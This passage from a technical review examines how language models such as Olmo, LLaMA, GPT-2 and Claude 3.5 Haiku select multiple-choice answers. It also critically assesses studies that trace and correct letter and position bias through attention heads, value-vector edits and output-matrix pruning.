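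In Olmo, which has 32 layers, the answer changed at layer 24 on Colors. Layer 24 was also decisive on HellaSwag, where layers 22 and 23 had small effects. Patching attention and feed-forward outputs separately showed that attention was responsible. When the researchers patched one head at a time on part of HellaSwag, a single head in layer 24 accounted for the effect.

At that point the choice doesn't yet appear as a letter. The logit lens shows the predicted letter's score rising most at layers 26 and 29. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 widens the gap between that letter and the others. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer add noticeably to any answer symbol's score, and some of these heads specialize in particular letters.

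Olmo's feed-forward layers raised the scores of all four letters together, whereas most of Chinchilla's favoured one or two. The models may differ in this, but the contrast could also arise because Wiegreffe and colleagues averaged their Olmo results over questions with different correct letters. A layer that favours A would help when A is correct and hurt when it isn't, so its preference could nearly vanish from the average.

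The head in layer 24 may pass on the right answer's place in the list rather than its letter. When both prompts use A/B/C/D and only the place of the right answer changes, its letter changes too, so patching between them can't separate the two effects. Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched between prompts using A/B/C/D and 1/2/3/4, with the right answer in the same place. Only the symbol differed, and layer 29 became important. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's place and layer 29 encodes the symbol found there. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes a similar hypothesis from other work, in which the model identifies the answer's place in the list and then uses that index to retrieve the symbol.

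If this is right, position bias and label bias can enter at different depths. An error at layer 24 would pass the wrong position to the later heads, which would then correctly output that position's symbol, while an error at layer 29 would attach the wrong symbol to the right position. In the ordinary layout, both errors can produce the same letter.

The later step is visible when the options have unfamiliar symbols. With options labelled Q/Z/R/X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, then switched abruptly to the symbols in the prompt, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23 of 28. Another random set, O/E/B/P, produced the same pattern, but 1/2/3/4 did not. Patching agrees with the lens here, as activations from the prompts with random letters introduced the new symbol decisively only from layer 29 on. A model that first has to replace a habitual letter has few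 layers left to do so, which could explain some of the sensitivity to the choice of symbols.

Qwen also showed an early preference for A with ordinary labels. A had a clear advantage in the lens at layer 20, which Wiegreffe and colleagues think may come from how common the token is in text. Later layers overcame this preference, and from layer 22 on, Qwen processed the four letters much alike.

All of these measurements come from questions that the model answered correctly, and patching required a correct answer to both versions. They show how a correct choice reaches the output, but they might not reveal the components that cause biased errors, particularly if those components favor one letter equally in both versions.

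Wiegreffe and colleagues have some evidence on weaker models from checkpoints saved during Olmo 7B's training. The base model's accuracy on Colors rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. At first it favored the right letter by only a small margin, which kept growing with further training. The finished model's margins were also small on benchmarks that were hard for it, even when it answered correctly. They suggest that small margins are why minor edits to the weights can reduce label bias, as Li and Gao found such edits did in GPT-2. By the same reasoning, a slight push towards a letter would be enough to cause the bias.

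### Reading the choice from a single head

If one attention head selects an option before the model produces a letter, a researcher could read the choice from that head and ignore the letter. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kushnareva et al., 2024) did this with models from the LLaMA family by looking for "select-and-copy" heads, which concentrate their attention on one option and copy information from it.

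They score option *i* in either of two ways:

$$S_{QK}(i) = q_N \cdot k_{t_i}, \qquad S_{Att}(i) = a_{N,t_i}$$

*N* is the last token of the prompt, and *tᵢ* is usually the line break after option *i*. Because *tᵢ* comes after the option's text, it can hold information about that text, which the label can't. The first score compares the head's query at *N* with its key at *tᵢ*. The second is the attention weight the head assigns from *N* to *tᵢ*. The two scores can rank the options differently because the first leaves out the rotation that LLaMA models apply to queries and keys to encode distance. With either score, the prediction is the option that scores highest.

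To find a good head, the researchers tested every head on 5% of a dataset and used the most accurate one for the rest. They also added two options that were never correct, "None of the above" and "I don't know". The table compares the model's own letter with the best head's query-key score, with no solved examples in the prompt. The columns for both orders count only questions answered correctly both before and after a random shuffle of the option texts.

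| Model and benchmark | Letter | Head | Letter, both orders | Head, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B, CosmosQA | 29.6% | 58.2% | 19.4% | 44.3% |
| LLaMA3-8B, HellaSwag | 33.5% | 60.9% | 15.8% | 50.8% |
| LLaMA3-70B, HellaSwag | 82.5% | 82.1% | 76.1% | 75.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B, MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| LLaMA-30B, MMLU | 50.4% | 45.2% | 37.9% | 30.7% |

CosmosQA tests reading comprehension. The head did far better than the model's output in the first two rows, where the output was not much above chance, but it had no advantage in the last three. Tulchinskii and colleagues think the method suits MMLU least because MMLU questions depend on general knowledge, while the score measures how well an option's text fits the question.

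If a head picks the right option more often than the model's output does, the information needed for a better answer was available in a middle layer, and the model failed to turn it into the right letter. The failure could occur during binding or later, for example when a feed-forward layer adds a preference for "A". The clearest example is the researchers' synthetic task, which asks which option matches a given word, with that word listed among the options. Taking answers from the best head instead of the output raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on this task by almost 60 points, to nearly perfect. The question contains the answer, so missing knowledge can't explain the model's errors.

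The comparison favours the head in one respect, because the researchers used correct answers to select it from many candidates, whereas the model's output involved no such selection. They also repeated the selection after shuffling the options, so the figures for both orders may combine results from two heads. Two findings suggest that the result isn't just due to chance in the selection. In LLaMA2-7B, heads 20 and 24 in layer 14 did well on all four benchmarks, and on the synthetic task they kept working with up to 24 options while the model's own output fell below chance. The researchers could also find such heads without an answer key, by looking for ones that attend strongly to the line breaks after options and don't always favour the same option.

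Being able to read a good answer from a head doesn't prove that the model uses that head. To test this, Tulchinskii and colleagues zeroed the ten heads with the best attention scores in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy dropped sharply on most datasets, sometimes below chance. For comparison, they also removed ten random heads from the middle layers, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation.

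The two best heads were both biased, head 20 in layer 14 towards A and D and head 24 in the same layer towards B and C. Selection bias can therefore already be present when the model compares the options, before it outputs a letter. Combining heads with opposite biases may partly cancel the bias, and removing one of them could make it worse. Because the options kept their usual labels in the usual order, the heads' biases could be towards letters or positions.

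*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports "decision heads" that also attend mainly to the text of options, and describes them as closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to Chinchilla's correct letter heads. The distinction matters when trying to remove a bias, because disabling a head that attends to labels mainly affects how the model names its choice, while disabling one that attends to option text can change the choice itself.

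### "Correct answer" features

These studies show where heads attend but explain little about why the last token's query matches one option better than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addresses that question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features. Researchers name a feature after the kind of text that activates it.

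An attention score multiplies a vector at the query token by one at the key token. If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into a contribution from each pair:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Features with directions *uᵢ* are active with strength *aᵢ* at the last token, and features with directions *vⱼ* are active with strength *bⱼ* at the option. The head's matrix *W* determines which pairs of these features increase attention from the last token to the option.

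In the researchers' example, Haiku answers "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The researchers found "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. In a small group of heads, these features raised the attention score by interacting with features at the last token that signal that a multiple-choice answer is needed. The heads always tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the prompt called for one.

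The researchers tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on B's tokens, either alone or while strengthening it on the tokens of A or C, and the model's answer changed. They defined B's tokens as everything from the text of B up to the text of C, including the label "(C)". A label can contain information about the options before it, and one of the heads in Chinchilla did attend to the label after the correct one.

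Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, call a head an answer selection head if it matches "correct answer" features at the options with "need an answer" features at the last token, whatever else it does. In ordinary questions, such heads attend more to the right answer and copy its letter to the last token. Goel and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

In *HeadVis* (2026), Luger, Kamath and colleagues examined one of these heads on a wide range of text, and none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. In the examples they analysed, when the model was about to produce content it had marked as relevant, the head copied that content. It did this in multiple-choice questions, a sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers. Different features were active in each case, but the head's key weights mapped them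 close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they say they are not fully convinced because they looked at only a handful of examples.

On that account, being correct is only one way an option can be relevant, so the same head could in principle select an answer to an opinion question. This remains a conjecture because none of the three worked examples is an opinion question.

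Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the "correct answer" features arise. These features seem to combine a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question, but the error terms hide the rest. A simpler task, in which Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow, gives a clue. "Concordance heads" attended from the colour to the banana when the two fitted, and "discordance heads" did so when they didn't. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". The same heads also appeared to distinguish correct sums from incorrect ones. In the banana task, the researchers found no clear sign that Haiku first worked out the colour and then compared it with the statement.

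A model could judge an option similarly, by checking whether it fits the question without first producing an answer. But the yes-or-no task involves only one statement, so it doesn't show how a model compares several options that all fit to some degree.

### Options that come before the question

Because of the causal mask, a "correct answer" feature on an option's tokens can depend only on those tokens and earlier ones. If the prompt lists the options before the question, the model can't compute this feature when it processes the options, and it can't add the feature to their tokens later. A model that still answers well must find the right option another way.

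The problem can arise in the usual order too. Suppose a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is "rock". Whether rock wins depends on the second option, which the model hasn't read yet. No fixed score for rock works against both paper and scissors, whereas in a question about the largest city, each option could carry an estimate of its size for a later head to compare. Preferences can be relative in the same way as rock-paper-scissors, if how good an option is depends on the alternative.

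An informal experiment on Llama 3 models tested the first case. It used three combinations of model and task in which the model scored at least 90% whether the question came before or after the options. These included the 70B instruction-tuned model on easy school science questions and a 3B model that only had to find a given word among the options. For each order, the experimenter ranked the heads by their direct effect on the right letter and kept the top ones that together supplied 80% of that effect. The two lists were almost the same, and the strongest heads ranked the same in both.

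Since "correct answer" features can't explain the models' choices when the options come first, the similarity suggests that the models mainly use something else in both orders. The experimenter acknowledges that such features may still be one mechanism among several, that the test covers only Llama 3, and that a list of heads is an incomplete description. A circuit based on "correct answer" features might also act indirectly or use the same heads.

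Indirect action is a serious possibility because, in Chinchilla, the head that found the right option had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. Ranking heads by direct effect mainly selects those that output the letter, and these could stay the same while the model finds the option in a different way. Patching the heads that supply those heads' queries, in both orders, would be a stronger test. Most models also lost some accuracy when the options came first, as expected if "correct answer" features normally help.

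Lieberum and colleagues suggested a mechanism that would work in either order. They speculated that the last token holds a compressed version of the question, each option's final token holds a summary of its text, and a content gatherer finds the best match. The model then wouldn't need to mark an option as correct in advance, because the matching would happen at the last token, after the model has processed all the text. Position bias could arise at this step if summaries were easier to match in some positions than in others.

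## Feed-forward and output weights that favour one letter

A feed-forward value vector that points towards a letter can favour it whatever the options contain. Li and Gao searched for such vectors in OpenAI's GPT-2 models, released in 2019. They studied questions that the models got wrong, whereas the work on Chinchilla and Olmo had traced correct answers.

Li and Gao used five sets of questions and kept only those whose right answer was not A, so every "A" was a mistake. Two of the sets come from tasks that GPT-2 does well as ordinary text. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads that Lisa and Rachel went to the garden and that Lisa gave a bone to someone, and has to continue with "Rachel". In the greater-than task, it reads that a war began in 1732 and has to complete the year in which it ended. When Li and Gao rewrote both tasks as multiple-choice questions with a wrong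 option at A, the models began to fail. The other three sets were puzzles about the order of three objects, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

| Share answered "A" | Small (124M) | Medium (355M) | Large (774M) | XL (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 2 options | 45.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 85.8% |
| Ordering puzzles, 3 options | 63.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Greater-than, 4 options | 32.1% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
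| ARC-Challenge, 4 options | 54.6% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 69.9% |
| CommonsenseQA, 5 options | 34.8% | 81.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% |

The bias doesn't increase steadily with model size. It is strongest in GPT-2 Large, while GPT-2 XL answered "A" to only 17% of the ordering puzzles. The bias also appears without meaningful content. When the researchers filled the questions and options with random words, GPT-2 Small answered "A" 65% of the time and XL 100%. Because A was always the first option, the preference may be for the letter or for the position.

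### Value vectors that point towards "A"

To find the source, Li and Gao applied the logit lens to the output of each feed-forward layer at the last token and subtracted the score of the right letter from the score of A. The difference peaked late in the network, at layer 9 of Small's 12 layers, layer 20 of Medium's 24, layer 34 of Large's 36, and layers 37, 38 and 44 of XL's 48 (counting from zero). The final one or two layers favoured the right letter over A, but not by enough to undo the earlier push toward A. These last layers may not be correcting an error, though, because a layer that lowers A on every prompt would give the same result, and the measurement didn't compare the right letter with the other wrong ones.

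Within the peak layers, Li and Gao ranked the value vectors by the size of their coefficient times their length and kept the top ten. They then flagged those for which the lens put A more than 4 points above the right letter. The table lists some of the flagged vectors and the tokens each one raises most. The last column gives accuracy on ARC after they edited that vector alone.

| Model | Layer, row | How often flagged | Top tokens | ARC after edit |
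|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9, 1853 | 100% | The, This, A, There, It | 100.0% |
| Small | 9, 2859 | 61.8% | A, In, The | 93.7% |
| Small | 9, 788 | 50.0% | and, in, to, or, a | 100.0% |
| Medium | 20, 3713 | 79.3% | a, an, another, something | 56.8% |
| Medium | 20, 1731 | 38.2% | first, First, 1 | 51.2% |
| Large | 34, 1541 | 100% | A, An, Aires, Ae | 96.7% |
| Large | 34, 2103 | 70.1% | romeda, maxwell, lvl, mobi | 49.7% |
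| XL | 44, 4967 | 98.0% | A, a, AIN, aic | 90.7% |
| XL | 38, 4191 | 100% | a, an, of, and | 97.4% |

Row 1541 in layer 34 of GPT-2 Large is the clearest case, since nearly all the tokens it promotes begin with a capital A. Li and Gao conclude that the models stored a preference for "A" during training, which appears as a bias when the prompt is in multiple-choice format.

The smaller models may favour "A" because they are starting to write an answer in words after "Answer:". GPT-2 uses the same token for the option letter "A" and for the article "A" at the start of a sentence. Row 1853 in GPT-2 Small raises words that often begin a sentence, and row 3713 in Medium raises articles. Consistent with this, in an example from Li and Gao's published version, a puzzle about three books, GPT-2 Small gave 17.1% to "A", 8.8% to "The", 3.5% to "On" and only 0.9% to the correct letter, B. If the model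 is starting a sentence, some of the apparent label bias in GPT-2 Small comes from not answering with a letter at all. Labelling the options Q, Z, R and X would test this, because a model that was starting a sentence would still produce "A".

The lens readings also don't measure the strength of each vector, because the lens applies the model's final normalisation before it converts a vector into scores, and this brings long and short vectors to the same size. The threshold of 4 therefore tests a vector's direction, not how much of A's lead the vector supplies in the actual run. A vector can also favour A over B without placing either letter near the top of its list, which may be how row 2103 in GPT-2 Large was flagged.

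### Editing the vector

Li and Gao then changed one value vector at a time and left all other weights alone:

$$v \leftarrow v - \lambda_1\, u_A + \lambda_2\, u_{B/C/D/E}, \qquad \lambda_1 = 1,\ \lambda_2 = 8$$

Here *u* is a letter's vector in the output matrix, so the edit subtracts the direction that raises A and adds eight times the direction that raises another letter. The test used only questions that the model had wrongly answered with "A", so accuracy before the edit was 0%. Editing row 1853 brought GPT-2 Small to 100% on all five sets, and editing row 1541 brought GPT-2 Large to between 96.7% and 100%. GPT-2 Medium improved less, reaching 99.4% on IOI but only 26.9% on CommonsenseQA.

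The edited GPT-2 Small's perfect score on school science questions is surprising for a model with 124 million parameters. The unedited model averaged 46.5% across the five sets with two solved examples in the prompt. Either the edit let the model use a great deal of knowledge it already had, or it directly determined which letter the model gave.

The equation points to the second explanation. Li and Gao use "B/C/D/E" throughout for the correct letter of each question, and if the edit follows the same notation, it adds the right answer to the weights. But in the published version, they say they evaluated the edited models on a held-out tenth of each set without access to the answer key. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the results fit only an edit that adds the right answer.

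The added letter must have varied at least between question sets, and probably from question to question. Most of the edited vectors' token lists begin with C, yet several of these vectors score near 100% on the IOI questions, which have no option C. In the greater-than set, the right answers fall equally on B, C and D, so always adding C would make the model answer "C" far too often. Adding all the letters equally would leave the choice among them to the model, which would then have to choose correctly almost every time without help from the edit.

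One held-out score is also inconsistent with the listed size of its test set. Li and Gao list three questions in the held-out set of ordering puzzles, so accuracy could only be 0%, 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, but they report 92.3% for GPT-2 XL at one setting of λ₂.

### A steered letter or a recovered answer

In a simplified calculation, eight-ninths of the right letter's gain over A comes from adding the right letter's vector, and the rest comes from subtracting A's. The calculation assumes that all letters' output vectors have length 1 and the same cosine *c* with one another, and it ignores normalisation and later layers. Let *k* be the coefficient of the edited vector, and let *s* = *k*(1 − *c*). Subtracting the vector for A lowers A's logit by *s* relative to the other letters. Adding eight times the right letter's vector raises that letter's logit by 8*s* relative to all the others, so the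 right letter gains 9*s* on A in total.

The next table applies this to invented scores, with *s* = 0.5. The right answer is B, but without A's advantage the model would choose C.

| Change to the value vector | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | A |
| Subtract A once | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | A |
| Subtract A six times | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | C |
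| Subtract A once, add B eight times | 5.5 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | B |
| Subtract A once, add D eight times | 5.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 | D |

Only the third row removes the bias, so that the answer depends on the model's own preference. The fifth row produces a wrong answer as reliably as the fourth produces the right one.

In a test of the same kind in their appendix, Li and Gao kept the subtraction constant and reduced the amount added. These are the results on ARC.

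| λ₂ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, row 1853 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 93.0% | 63.9% | 16.8% | 1.3% |
| Large, row 1541 | 96.7% | 95.7% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 80.7% | 65.1% | 37.5% |

As the added push shrank, GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell to 1.3%, with A subtracted in full and twice the other letter still added (λ₂ = 2). If subtracting A had let the models use what they had learned, accuracy should have levelled off at a modest figure. The series stops at λ₂ = 2, so it doesn't include λ₂ = 0, which would isolate the effect of removing A.

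Comparing two vectors in GPT-2 Small also suggests that an edit's success doesn't depend on how clearly the original vector pointed to A. Row 2859 has "A" as its top token, while row 788 mainly raises words such as "and" and "in", and the researchers flagged row 788 less often. Yet editing row 788 gave 100% on all five sets, while editing row 2859 gave only 44.6% on IOI. Success probably depends on how strongly the prompt activates the vector, because a larger activation coefficient amplifies whatever the edit added.

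The experiment shows that a large enough change to one value vector can determine which letter GPT-2 outputs. It doesn't establish that the vector caused the "A" answers, or that the model had encoded the right ones. Setting the vector to zero and counting how often the model still answers "A" would test the causal claim. The edit is also useless as a remedy because it requires the right letter, and anyone who has that letter doesn't need the model's answer. Questions about opinions or preferences have no right letter to add.

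Because Li and Gao excluded every question whose answer is A, their results don't show whether an edited model can still choose A when it should. They also tested the edited models on the original text versions of two tasks, in which the model completes a sentence and no letters appear. The models averaged between 78.8% and 91.1% on IOI, depending on size, and between 96.1% and 98.5% on greater-than. Li and Gao acknowledge some damage but don't consider it serious.

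### The attention heads in GPT-2

Li and Gao used the same lens comparison to pick out two attention heads in each model that favour A, mostly in the later layers. In GPT-2 Small, these were head 1 in layer 8 and head 8 in layer 10. On an IOI question whose answer was B, both attended more from the final colon to the label "A" than to "B".

To test the heads, the researchers swapped two attention weights at the last token, giving the label of the right answer the weight that A had received and the other way round. This intervention uses the answer key explicitly. It worked well for only one head, head 12 in layer 18 of GPT-2 Medium:

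| Question set | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|
| IOI | 92.5% |
| Ordering puzzles | 21.8% |
| Greater-than | 3.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7% |

Accuracy for the other seven heads was usually zero and never rose above 13%. One head in XL reached 12.9% on the ordering puzzles, but that is only four questions out of 31.

Li and Gao conclude that feed-forward layers matter more than attention heads for this bias, but their two interventions are too different to support that comparison. The swap only redistributes a head's existing attention, whereas the weight edit adds a strong new signal favouring the right letter. The IOI result for GPT-2 Medium is still some of the better causal evidence in the study, because moving one head's attention from A to B changed most of the answers without adding any outside signal to the weights. In the other models, the bias may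 be spread over many heads, so correcting one head may leave enough bias to decide the answer. Later work that removes symbol-focused heads altogether tests their role more directly.

### Bias Node Pruning

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, changed the output matrix of three larger models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Bloomz-7b1 and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama-3 favoured D and Bloomz favoured A, and both preferences were stronger among wrong answers.

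Their method, Bias Node Pruning, starts from a vector that is meant to represent the bias. They put the options of a question in every possible order, which gives 24 versions for four options, and record the model's internal vector *z* for each. The bias vector for the question is the average over the versions that the model got wrong minus the average over those it got right:

$$b_x = \bar{z}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{z}_{\text{right}}$$

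They use only questions that the model answers correctly in half to two-thirds of the option orders, and average the result over 32 such questions. The text of the options is the same in every order, so the subtraction should remove most of the effect of content. If the model's mistakes are mainly "D" answers, the vector will point towards D, since the right answers are spread over all four letters. The vector may also contain anything else that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, such as the model's uncertainty.

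The vector was longest in the final layers, which Choi and colleagues take as a sign that the bias is strongest there. However, residual-stream vectors tend to grow with depth, so a longer difference between two of them isn't necessarily more important.

The next step selects the weights to remove. Each dimension *i* of the residual stream has its own row in the output matrix *W*, with one entry for every token *j* in the vocabulary. The method gives each dimension the score

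$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j} b_i\, W_{ij}$$

and sets the rows with the highest scores to zero. Choi and colleagues removed 32 rows in Llama-3 and Mistral and 128 in Bloomz. They put the share of weights removed at 0.002% in the main text and at about 0.05% in the appendix. The second figure is right for Llama-3, whose vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, because 32 rows of that length hold some 4 million of its 8 billion weights.

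The score sums a dimension's effect on the logits of all tokens, but raising every logit by the same amount changes no probabilities. Suppose one dimension of the bias adds 1 to the logit of D and subtracts 1 from the logit of A. Its score is zero, so the method keeps it. Another dimension that adds 0.1 to the logit of every token gets a very high score, although it has no effect on which letter is most likely. A more direct rule would compare a dimension's effect on D with its effect on A, B and C.

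Pruning by this score might still reduce bias, since a dimension with large weights overall may also strongly affect the letters. A comparison with 32 randomly chosen rows would show whether the bias vector matters. Choi and colleagues instead varied the number of rows and the source of the vector. A vector computed on ARC reduced the imbalance on CommonsenseQA by 36%, compared with 22% for CommonsenseQA's own vector. They infer that the vector captures a general bias, but the result would look similar if the choice of rows made little difference.

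In Choi and colleagues' account, the bias reaches the output matrix as part of the residual stream, and pruning cuts off some of the routes by which it affects the letters. The source could be an earlier feed-forward layer or attention head, so even successful pruning wouldn't show that the output matrix causes the bias. Computing the vector also requires an answer key, which opinion questions lack. A researcher could use a vector computed from exam questions, but the method has been tested only on questions with right answers.

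### Separating pruning from the added option

Choi and colleagues combine pruning with a prompt change they call Auxiliary Option Injection. They add the option "I don't know" and then take the most probable of the original options. Their headline improvement of 24.9% for Llama-3 on ARC is relative and comes from both changes together. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 65.3%.

They measure bias with the Choice Kullback–Leibler Divergence (CKLD), which compares the share of right answers at each letter, *p*, with the share of the model's answers that go to it, *q*:

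$$\text{CKLD} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

CKLD is zero when the model's choices and the right answers have the same distribution over the letters. If the right answers are spread evenly over four letters and a model chooses D 70% of the time and the others 10% each, CKLD is 0.43. Choi and colleagues introduced it because older measures such as RStd do not account for how often each letter is right. In their simulations, the older measures did not reach their minimum when the distribution of the model's choices matched that of an uneven answer key.

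CKLD uses only totals, so a model that guesses evenly at random also scores close to zero. It tends to fall as accuracy rises, because correct answers match the key.

The study reports each change separately, which makes it possible to tell them apart. The table gives accuracy on ARC, with CKLD in brackets.

| Model | Unchanged | Pruning only | Added option only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 52.3% (0.494) | 56.7% (0.302) | 60.7% (0.231) | 65.3% (0.124) |
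| Bloomz | 43.9% (0.283) | 46.8% (0.191) | 48.9% (0.147) | 48.8% (0.088) |
| Mistral | 67.4% (0.040) | 67.2% (0.040) | 69.8% (0.019) | 69.5% (0.019) |

Pruning raised Llama-3's accuracy by 4.4 points, and the added option raised it by 8.4. In Mistral, pruning had almost no effect on any benchmark. Across the three models and the three main benchmarks (ARC, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU), the added option alone gave higher accuracy than pruning alone in eight of nine cases. The exception was Bloomz on MMLU-Redux, which scored 31.0% after pruning and 29.5% with the added option. Llama-3's gains held up over eight runs with randomly shuffled options, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

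Adding the option doesn't require access to weights, so the researchers could also test it on Claude 3 models. Haiku improved from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC, while Sonnet, which started at 86.9%, gained less than one percentage point.

It is unclear why the extra option helps. The idea came from surveys of people, where unsure respondents can choose "I don't know". But Llama-3's accuracy on ARC also improved, to 63.4%, when the extra option was "I know the answer", while Mistral's fell to 11.4%, lower than it would get by always choosing one letter. An extra option at the end may instead absorb a preference for the last place. That fits Llama-3's preference for D, but Choi and colleagues found that the extra option also worked for Llama-3 at the top of the list, with 67.9% accuracy. They don't specify whether these variants included pruning. Either way, the gain from the extra option can't count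 as evidence about a particular set of weights.

Pruning the output matrix also worsens performance outside multiple-choice questions, because the model uses this matrix for every token it writes. With 32 rows removed, Llama-3's ROUGE-1 score for summarising news articles, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, fell from 20.4 to 16.6, and its accuracy at classifying sentiment fell from 22.0% to 20.6%. Choi and colleagues regard these losses as minor for a method aimed at multiple-choice questions.

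### Letter scores and written answers

One comparison in Choi and colleagues' Llama-3 results raises doubts about what the pruning corrects. In the main experiments, they read the answer from the letters' scores. To imitate a model whose scores are hidden, they also had Llama-3 write an answer and matched it to the option with the most similar wording. The table again gives accuracy, with CKLD in brackets.

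| Benchmark | Letter scores, unchanged model | Letter scores, pruning and added option | Written answers, unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 52.3% (0.494) | 65.3% (0.124) | 65.7% (0.007) |
| MMLU-Redux | 41.8% (0.589) | 48.3% (0.288) | 51.9% (0.034) |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4% (0.095) | 68.1% (0.049) | 69.9% (0.003) |

Reading the unchanged model's written answers gave better accuracy and less imbalance than both interventions together. Much of Llama-3's preference for D thus seems to depend on how the researchers extracted its answer. For Mistral, however, written answers were less accurate, scoring 55.2% on ARC compared with 67.4% for letter scores.

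The scoring rule may be partly responsible. Each letter has two tokens, one with a space in front and one without, and Choi and colleagues add their logits. This amounts to multiplying their probabilities, so a form the model would almost never write counts as much as the usual one. If the usual form has a logit of 10 for A and 8 for D, and the unusual form has 1 for A and 4 for D, the sums are 11 and 12. The rule then selects D, although the model is about seven times as likely to write "A" as "D". Adding the probabilities of the two forms would select A.

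Whether this happened in Llama-3 depends on its logits. If it did, pruning the output matrix partly corrected an imbalance that the scoring rule had created, so the improvement is weaker evidence of why the model itself would favour a letter.

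## Attention heads that fix on option symbols instead of option text

Correcting one attention head at a time rarely changed GPT-2's biased answers. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) switched off 32 of LLaMA2-7B's 1,024 heads together. They wanted to explain symbol-set sensitivity (which they call "option symbol bias"), the change in accuracy when one set of option symbols replaces another.

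That name can mislead, because *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) uses it for a preference among letters, which is label bias. A model can be sensitive to the symbols without favouring any of them. It can also be extremely biased without being sensitive to the symbol set. For example, a model that always picks the first option scores about 25% with any symbols. Correcting one problem may therefore leave the other in place. When *One Bias Score, Two Factors* divided out the letter preference that PriDe estimates, answers changed about as often as before, but the changed answers leaned less towards particular letters.

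### How much the symbols matter

Yang and colleagues tested five open models on MMLU and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from middle-school and high-school exams. They labelled the same options A–D, i–iv, 1–4 or x1–x4, and took the most probable symbol as the model's answer.

| Model | MMLU, A–D | MMLU, i–iv | RACE-Middle, A–D | RACE-Middle, i–iv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 36.52% | 25.51% | 46.93% | 26.04% |
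| LLaMA2-13B | 50.11% | 42.55% | 65.18% | 59.47% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 62.55% | 61.43% | 83.84% | 80.08% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 60.07% | 58.51% | 78.48% | 65.67% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.25% | 43.21% | 80.36% | 54.46% |

Mistral-7B lost almost 26 points on RACE-Middle when Roman numerals replaced letters as the option symbols. Roman numerals gave the lowest accuracy of the four symbol sets in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In the LLaMA2 family, the loss on MMLU shrank with model size, from 11 points to about one. LLaMA3-8B lost less than 2 points on MMLU but almost 13 on RACE-Middle, so a small loss on one benchmark doesn't rule out a large one on another.

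Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may confuse "i" with the pronoun "I", and that x1–x4, the option symbols that worked best for LLaMA2-7B, benefit from their frequent use in mathematics. They did not test either idea. Even with a solved example in the prompt, LLaMA2-7B scored 38.55% on MMLU with letters and 27.62% with Roman numerals.

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, found even larger differences in 20 instruction-tuned models. Average accuracy on MMLU was 63.1% when the options were labeled with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. However, they counted an answer as correct only if the output matched the right symbol exactly. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 scored 63.6% with numbers and 0% with letters. Always answering "A" would have scored about 25%, so the zero probably reflects answers in the wrong format. Yang and colleagues avoided this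 problem by comparing only the probabilities of the listed symbols. Even with exact matching, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and OLMo-2 models varied by little more than one percentage point across the three symbol sets.

### Finding heads by changing only the symbols

To find the heads involved, Yang and colleagues used path patching on pairs of prompts that differ only in their symbols, for example A–D in the reference prompt and i–iv in the other. They ran the model on the reference prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the other prompt, and held the other activations at their reference values. They scored each head by

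$$e = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{patched}} - \text{logit}_{\text{reference}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{reference}} - \text{logit}_{\text{other}}}$$

and averaged over many pairs. Suppose the right answer's logit is 10 with the reference prompt, 6 with the other prompt and 9.6 after patching one head. The score is −0.4 divided by 4, or −0.1, which means that this head alone carries a tenth of the difference between the two prompts.

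Yang and colleagues counted a head as a key component if its score was beyond −0.04. In LLaMA2-7B, only a few heads passed this threshold, nearly all of them between layers 15 and 25. LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B also had a few influential heads in their middle and later layers.

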